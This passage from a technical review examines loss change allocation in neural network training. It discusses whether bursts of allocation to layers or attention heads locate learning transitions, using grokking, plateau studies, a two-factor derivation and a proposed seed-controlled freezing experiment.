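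The first factor is the average slope along the step. The second, $u_{s,i,k}$, is the part of the parameter's movement that comes from example $k$, with its sign reversed. The final prediction is the initial one minus all these terms and minus separate terms for weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. If $f$ is the loss, summing the terms over the training examples, including weight decay, and reversing the sign gives the allocation in LCA. Summing over the parameters instead gives a path kernel, which compares the gradients of a test example and a training example along the whole run.

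Momentum spreads an example's effect over later steps. Late in training, with an averaging constant of 0.9, an example contributes 0.1 of its gradient to the average in the step that uses it, 0.09 in the next step and 0.081 in the one after. An example also affects the average squared gradient that AdamW uses to scale each movement, but Eichin and colleagues treat that scaling as given, so they don't credit this effect separately.

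The terms reproduced every classification decision of three small trained models with 100 points along each step, but only 75 percent of a transformer's decisions with ten points. Even this finer version of the integral therefore needs a numerical check.

That transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. It showed grokking, in which a model first memorizes its training data and generalizes much later. It got almost all the training examples right by about step 800, but reached full accuracy on new examples only at step 1,939. Eichin and colleagues calculated each layer's importance over time. The final matrix, which scores the possible answers, was most important during memorization. The importance of the attention and feed-forward layers peaked next, and then the final matrix peaked again. The embeddings became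 important late, and their importance was still rising as that of the other layers fell.

Importance here is a sum of absolute values across predictions, so a peak shows that a layer changed the outputs but not whether it improved them. Eichin and colleagues therefore tested their interpretation by moving layers between models. New models that started with the finished model's attention layer and first feed-forward matrix generalized within 200 steps, without a separate memorization phase. The attention layer alone was enough for this. Putting the finished model's embeddings, second feed-forward matrix and final matrix into earlier checkpoints improved their accuracy, while other combinations reduced it. These experiments support the conclusion that the middle of the network learned a general solution first and the outer layers then adapted to it.

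The terms were less useful for predicting the effect of removing training data. On a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, Eichin and colleagues compared predictions from the terms with the results of models retrained on half of the examples. The correlation was 0.06, about the same as TracIn's 0.05. They stress that the terms describe one run and are not causal.

They also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Little other research divides the loss change of larger decoder models among their layers. At each of 37 checkpoints, they simulated one update with a new batch and divided the resulting loss change on a separate batch, which avoids the bias from using the same batch twice. Early in training, the feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the improvement. After about step 60,000, the attention layers and the lower and middle layers gained influence. In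 the smaller causal models of 2022, by contrast, the feed-forward matrices kept lowering the loss after the attention matrices had mostly stopped.

The terms matched the simulated loss changes with an average error of less than 0.01 percent. But each simulated update lowered the loss by only 0.0006 on average, or about 0.02 across all 37. The layer profile also leaves out the momentum from earlier batches, whose influence changed sign from one checkpoint to the next. The profile therefore describes how new gradients acted at 37 moments in training, and cannot show whether the shift near step 60,000 was abrupt or how the layers divided the whole fall in the loss.

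## Whether bursts of allocation locate a transition

Suppose an attention head's allocation becomes much more negative for a few hundred steps, and the model acquires a new ability during the same steps. It is tempting to conclude that the ability arose at that time and in that head. This conclusion depends on four premises:

1. A transition produces a burst of allocation.
2. A few components receive most of the burst.
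3. Those components carry out the new computation.
4. Comparable bursts are rare at other times.

We can use a burst of allocation to tell when a transition happened only if transitions produce bursts and little else does. To identify the heads responsible, we also need the allocation to be concentrated in a few heads, and those heads to be the ones that caused the transition. So we could date a transition correctly from a burst and still misidentify the heads.

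Allocations add up to the change in loss, so a burst in the total for the whole network is a steep stretch of the loss curve, and its timing adds no new information. Only bursts in separate components, or in the loss on selected examples, can add any.

### Changes that begin before the loss falls

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to read 16 numbers and write the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly. The correct attention pattern for this task is known, so they could measure the share of attention on the correct positions. That share rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, and much of the early rise came between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely fell.

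The allocations of all parameters over those 100 steps must add up to almost zero, so the attention matrices could have had a large negative allocation only if other parameters had cancelled it. A burst at the drop would therefore mark when the change in attention reduced the loss, not when the change began.

Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, reports an even longer lead. Each string in the task has $K$ possible answers, and a two-character selector identifies the correct one. A model of about 600,000 parameters did not use the selector at first, which left the loss at $\ln K$, or 3.00 nats for 20 answers. To detect when the model began to use the selector, Sahasrabudhe shuffled the selectors within a batch and measured how much the loss rose. On average, this dependence appeared about halfway through the period before the loss dropped.

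Part of that lead comes from unequal thresholds. Sahasrabudhe counts dependence once shuffling raises the loss by 0.1 nats, but the wait ends only when the loss falls below half its plateau value, a drop of 1.5 nats when there are 20 answers. Even if the loss fell in step with growing use of the selector, dependence would pass its threshold first. Allocation might show an earlier start because it needs no such threshold.

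In grokking, allocation on the training set could miss most of the transition. Barez and colleagues describe a circuit for modular addition that grows while accuracy on held-out examples stays low. The training loss is already small by then, so there is little loss change left to allocate. Allocation on held-out examples could still show a burst.

A rare ability can also produce a burst too small to notice. If it lowers the loss on one token in 1,000 by 2 nats, the average loss falls by 0.002 nats. Over 200 steps, that is 0.00001 nats per step. In the earlier example with twenty overlapping skills, the loss fell 40 times as fast throughout the middle of the run.

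One remedy is to calculate allocation for a measure of the ability itself. Allocation works for a difference between two losses because the slope of a difference is the difference of the slopes. For example, Olsson and colleagues measured the benefit of longer text as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. If a head's allocation is −0.05 for the loss at the 500th token and −0.04 for the loss at the 50th, its allocation for the difference is −0.01.

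### Bursts at other times

If Kangaslahti and colleagues are right in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that breakthroughs are frequent, bursts are less useful as markers, because a burst probably marks a transition but perhaps not the one under study.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a one-layer model with eight heads to read 16 random bits and produce 16 new ones. Each output bit depends on whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits is odd or even. The model learned the output bits in separate jumps, so one run contained many transitions, and their timing and order varied with the random seed. An ordinary head total would combine these jumps, but allocating the loss on each output bit separately would tell them apart.

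Other bursts may not reflect a transition. A mini-batch with a large error can make every layer's allocation peak on the same step, and oscillation along a sharp direction can produce deep but temporary falls. Checking whether a burst repeats across seeds helps to rule these out. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Chang and colleagues that followed the loss on a million held-out tokens in five training runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly at consistent points across the runs, which mini-batch noise is unlikely to explain.

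But a real transition can happen at different steps in different runs. Baherwani and colleagues examined public checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The same ability appeared at different times, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. Averaging allocation across runs at each step would spread such a transition over many steps, so the runs should first be aligned by another sign of it, such as the attention pattern.

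Searching many heads over many intervals can also turn up bursts by chance. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads, observed over 100 intervals, has 14,400 head-interval pairs. If noise produces a burst of a given depth in one pair out of 1,000, about 14 will appear without any transition. A researcher who already knows when the ability arose can easily find one near that time.

### One head or many

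The Pythia experiments suggest that many heads contribute to a transition. Baherwani and colleagues used single prompts for tasks such as repeating a string and identifying an indirect object, where a model must name the person who receives something. For each run, they found the first checkpoint at which the correct next token was the most probable. They then copied one head's attention pattern from that checkpoint into the same head at the preceding checkpoint and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose.

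Combining the 16 heads with the largest effects closed the performance gap between the two checkpoints, while smaller sets closed only part of it. In the string task, the model needed both a head that attended to the previous token and a head that copied from an earlier token.

These results do not show the transition step by step, because Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart after step 1,000. The 16 patterns may have changed at different steps. Forcing the new attention patterns while keeping the old weights everywhere else can show that the patterns are enough to bring out the ability, but not how much of the loss change should be allocated to the matrices that produce them.

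In smaller models, fewer heads seem to be involved. One of the jumps in the 16-bit task coincided with a sharp narrowing of attention in two of the eight heads, between steps 2,500 and 3,000. In Sahasrabudhe's 16-head model, zeroing one first-layer head during the transition raised the loss by 1.72 nats. Zeroing the next most important head raised it by 1.07 nats, so even there the effect was not confined to a single head.

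A transition can also occur without a burst in any one head. Singh and colleagues found, for induction heads, that an abrupt drop in loss can come from the interaction of parts that each develop smoothly. Barez and colleagues point out that measurements of individual components may show only gradual change and still be correct.

### Two indispensable factors with unequal credit

Even a deep burst confined to one component can point away from half of the mechanism. The smallest example has two factors, which could stand for two heads that work in sequence. The derivation is original to this example and does not come from any of the studies discussed. Let the loss be

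$$L=\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$$

and let training follow gradient flow from $a=1$ and $b=0$. The loss starts at 0.5 and falls to zero. Under gradient flow, each factor's allocation grows at a rate of minus its squared slope. The slopes are $-(1-ab)b$ for $a$ and $-(1-ab)a$ for $b$, so at every moment the two factors share the credit in the ratio $b^2$ to $a^2$. At the start, all of it goes to $b$.

Gradient flow holds $a^2-b^2$ at its starting value of 1, so $a=\sqrt{1+b^2}$ throughout. Training ends when $ab=1$, at $a=1.272$ and $b=0.786$. The allocation of $b$ is then

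$$A_b=-\int_0^{0.786}(1-ab)\,a\,db=-\int_0^{0.786}\left(\sqrt{1+b^2}-b-b^3\right)db=-0.456$$

This leaves −0.044 for $a$, so $b$ gets 91 percent of the credit, although the final model fails if either factor is removed. The result doesn't depend much on gradient flow. If both factors moved at equal speed, as they roughly would under Adam, the split would be 0.424 for $b$ and 0.076 for $a$.

Ablation and freezing give different answers about the same run:

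| Measurement | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation over the run | −0.044 | −0.456 |
| Rise in loss if set to zero before training | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in loss if set to zero after training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Time for the error $1-ab$ to halve if this factor is frozen from the start | 0.69 | never |

With neither factor frozen, the error halves after 0.60 units of time. Freezing $a$ therefore causes only a slight delay, while freezing $b$ prevents learning. Allocation agrees with freezing in this example because both depend on how the factors move during the run. Ablation after training depends on their final values, and by that measure the two factors are equally important. Ablating either factor before training has no effect, because $b$ is already zero and $a$ does not affect the output while $b$ is zero.

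The starting point determines this split. If both factors start at 0.01, they stay equal by symmetry and each gets half the credit, about −0.25. The loss then also looks much more like a transition, staying above 0.45 until time 3.1 and falling below 0.05 by time 5.0. The final model computes the same function in both cases, so we cannot tell from its behaviour which split occurred.

### An early head that prepares an input

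An induction circuit has a similar structure, because its second-layer head depends on information that a first-layer head has copied from the previous token.

If the first-layer head is already in place ($a=1$) when the second-layer head begins to develop ($b=0$), the burst should appear mostly in the second layer. If both heads develop together from weak beginnings, they should share the burst more evenly. A researcher who saw a burst only in the second layer might overlook the first-layer head that supplies the second-layer head's input.

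The first case is plausible for some language models. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studied a two-layer attention-only transformer that developed its previous-token heads one stage before its induction heads. The two heads that became previous-token heads had earlier helped predict common word fragments and phrases. Parameter changes in such heads can be credited with lowering the loss on other predictions long before the induction circuit works, so the first-layer head's own burst may come too early for anyone to connect it with induction.

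The same problem could arise between attention and the layers that use its output. In Gopalani and Hu's model, attention moved towards the correct positions during the plateau. If the feed-forward block and the output matrix then did most of their learning during the drop, they would receive most of the burst, even though attention had been limiting the model's progress. But attention also continued to improve during the drop, so it might still receive a large share. The published curves are not enough to determine how the burst would be divided.

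When a task moves from one head to another, bursts of allocation may occur without any transition in performance. In the model that Wang and colleagues studied, a first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago" around step 8,500, and a second-layer head had taken over by the end of training. During such a handover, one head could have a positive allocation and the other a negative one while the loss stayed flat.

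### The refined local learning coefficient

Wang and colleagues track heads with a measure that depends on the shape of the loss around a checkpoint and does not use the movement of the weights. To calculate it for one head, they hold the rest of the network fixed. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings of the head's weights that change the loss by less than $t$. The refined local learning coefficient is

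$$\lambda=-\lim_{t\to0}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

For one weight at the bottom of a simple valley, the volume $V$ is proportional to $\sqrt t$. Halving $t$ multiplies $V$ by 0.71, so the coefficient $\lambda$ is 0.5. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. Roughly, a head has a high $\lambda$ if its weights must meet many conditions to keep the loss low.

At the end of the two-factor run, $a$ and $b$ both have a coefficient of 0.5 from either starting point, because each factor is at a minimum of the loss when the other is held fixed. The coefficient therefore indicates that both factors are necessary, even where allocation gives them very unequal credit. But it cannot show which factor's movement lowered the loss.

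Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling nearby weights with noisy gradient steps and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The method assumes that the checkpoint is a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training. They expect the ranking of heads to be more reliable than the estimated values.

The model had 16 heads: two previous-token heads, one current-token head, two induction heads and 11 heads that mostly predicted common sequences of tokens. Heads of the same type had similar curves over training, and automatic clustering of the curves recovered the types. Wang and colleagues had classified the heads by their behaviour, so the match is independent evidence that the curves reflect function.

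On samples of computer code, the coefficient also peaked several thousand steps later for one of the two induction heads than for the other. Wang and colleagues checked this timing by replacing one head's output at a time with its average and tracking how much the model still benefited from longer text. With either head ablated, the remaining benefit appeared when the other head's coefficient peaked. This is a good way to check a burst, because the ablation does not depend on the measure that suggested the dates.

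Barez and colleagues note that the refined coefficient takes a lot of computation and that researchers have demonstrated it only on toy models. They also describe most evidence for learning coefficients as retrospective, since researchers match changes in the curves to events they already know about. Wang and colleagues compared their coefficient with Hessian measures, Fisher information and ablations, but not with loss change allocation.

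### Ablating heads around a transition

An ablation at the end of training shows what a head does in the finished model, which may differ from what it did during its burst. In Wang and colleagues' model, one first-layer head helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" at step 8,500. By step 50,000, removing it mostly affected closing brackets. Only an ablation near the time of the burst could link the burst to the correct function.

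Sahasrabudhe's ablation during the transition meets this condition. It also identifies a first-layer head, which makes the model a useful test case for the two-factor argument. If that head formed during the plateau, its allocation at the drop might be small even though removing it raises the loss by 1.72 nats. Sahasrabudhe did not calculate allocation, and most of the results come from a single seed.

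Another of Sahasrabudhe's measurements, the cosine similarity between successive movements of the weights, dates the transition without using gradients. It was about 0.04 during the plateau, meaning the directions were almost unrelated, and rose to about 0.8 at the transition. Steady movement in one direction should make allocation accumulate, which supports the idea that this transition would produce a burst. The burst would probably be long, though, because with ten possible answers the model took from step 1,400 to step 2,400 to go from solving almost none of the groups of examples to solving most of them.

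Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help Pythia models distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared the models' vectors for each word with human ratings of how related its meanings were. Performance jumped at steps 1,000 and 2,000. In the 14-million-parameter model, two heads in the third layer increased their attention to the disambiguating word around the same time, and ablating the target heads made the model worse at the task.

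The correlation that first picked out these heads is weak evidence by itself. Performance and the heads' attention both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together will be correlated. The logarithm of the training step alone explained about 85 percent of the variation in performance. Most of the evidence here therefore comes from the ablation. A burst of allocation that coincides with a jump in performance is also weak evidence by itself, particularly when the checkpoints are widely spaced.

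### Changing attention during the plateau

Interventions during training are better evidence about the cause of a transition than bursts of allocation are. Gopalani and Hu multiplied the model's attention to the correct positions by a constant, starting at various training steps. A factor of 10 shortened the plateau, and factors of 0.2 and 0.5 lengthened it.

They also froze the embeddings and attention weights from a finished run and trained the remaining layers from scratch. The model learned much faster and without a significant plateau, even when the query and key matrices were the only attention matrices they froze. Freezing the final feed-forward block or the final embeddings instead left a long plateau. Since the embeddings alone did not help, the faster learning must come from the attention weights or from their combination with the embeddings.

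Baherwani and colleagues intervened in a similar way on the 16-bit task by adding a bonus to the attention scores for the three input bits that determined each output bit. The model then learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which suppressing syntactic attention in a masked language model delayed the grammatical ability that normally follows it.

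Together, these experiments are strong evidence that learning where to attend is a bottleneck, but they do not show that attention matrices receive most of the allocation when the loss drops. In the two-factor example, the error takes 4.6 units of time to halve when both factors start at 0.01. Starting $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0 reduces this to 0.60, so providing $a$ in advance removes the plateau. But $b$ receives 91 percent of the credit in the faster run. An intervention can therefore correctly show that $a$ held learning back even though the burst appears in $b$.

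The interventions in both synthetic tasks also gave the model part of the solution, because the researchers already knew the correct attention pattern and built it into the network. Delaying a transition by holding back one component is closer to the question that allocation is used to answer, because the model still has to learn the solution itself. None of these intervention studies compared its results with allocation.

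### A test that would decide the matter

A good test needs a circuit that researchers can recognize without looking at the loss. A two-layer attention-only model of the kind Wang and colleagues studied would work, because its attention patterns show when the previous-token and induction heads form. The 16-bit task would be a useful second case because each run contains many transitions and the correct attention pattern is known exactly.

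The experimenters would train at least ten seeds and calculate allocation at every step with Simpson's rule. They would use a fixed, held-out evaluation set and check that the allocations add up to the change in loss on that set. For each head they would save two sums, one for the average loss and one for the benefit from longer text. Before looking at the results, they would set the length of a burst and decide how to date it.

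To learn how large a burst can be without the transition, researchers could also train control models on text in which no pair of tokens repeats, so that an induction circuit brings no benefit. They would use the same evaluation set and record the largest burst in each control run. Taking the largest across all heads and times accounts for the number of places searched. If the largest burst in an ordinary run is no different from those in 20 control runs, it has about a 5 percent chance of being the largest of all 21. Removing repeated pairs also changes other statistics of the text, so a second comparison should use other intervals of the ordinary run in which the loss falls equally fast.

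To test the location, the experimenters would return to a checkpoint just before the induction pattern begins to form and start several continuations from it, a design Barez and colleagues call a forked-run experiment. In each continuation, the experimenters would freeze one head for a fixed number of steps and measure how long this delays the transition. With 16 heads and ten seeds, this takes 160 continuations, plus some unmodified ones with different data orders to show how much the timing of the transition varies by chance.

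The heads with the most negative allocation during the burst should then cause the longest delays when frozen. If allocation carried no information, the head with the most negative allocation would also cause the longest delay in one seed out of 16 on average, and in four or more of ten seeds only about 0.2 percent of the time. Beating chance is a weak test, so allocation should also predict the delays better than simpler measures, such as the distance each head moves or the size of its gradient. Comparing heads within each run avoids having to match them across seeds.

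A second set of continuations would reset one head to its starting values instead of freezing it. This would test for the failure in the two-factor example, where the necessary change in $a$ happens before the burst. If resetting a previous-token head causes a long delay, but freezing it does not and its allocation is small, then relying on the burst would identify the head that is still learning but miss the one that prepared its input.

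Allocation could correctly identify when a transition happens but not which heads are involved, or the reverse. If bursts consistently match the formation of the circuit and rarely occur in the controls, they can show which steps deserve closer study, even if the ranking of heads is wrong. The experimenters would then have to rely on freezing and resetting to find the heads.
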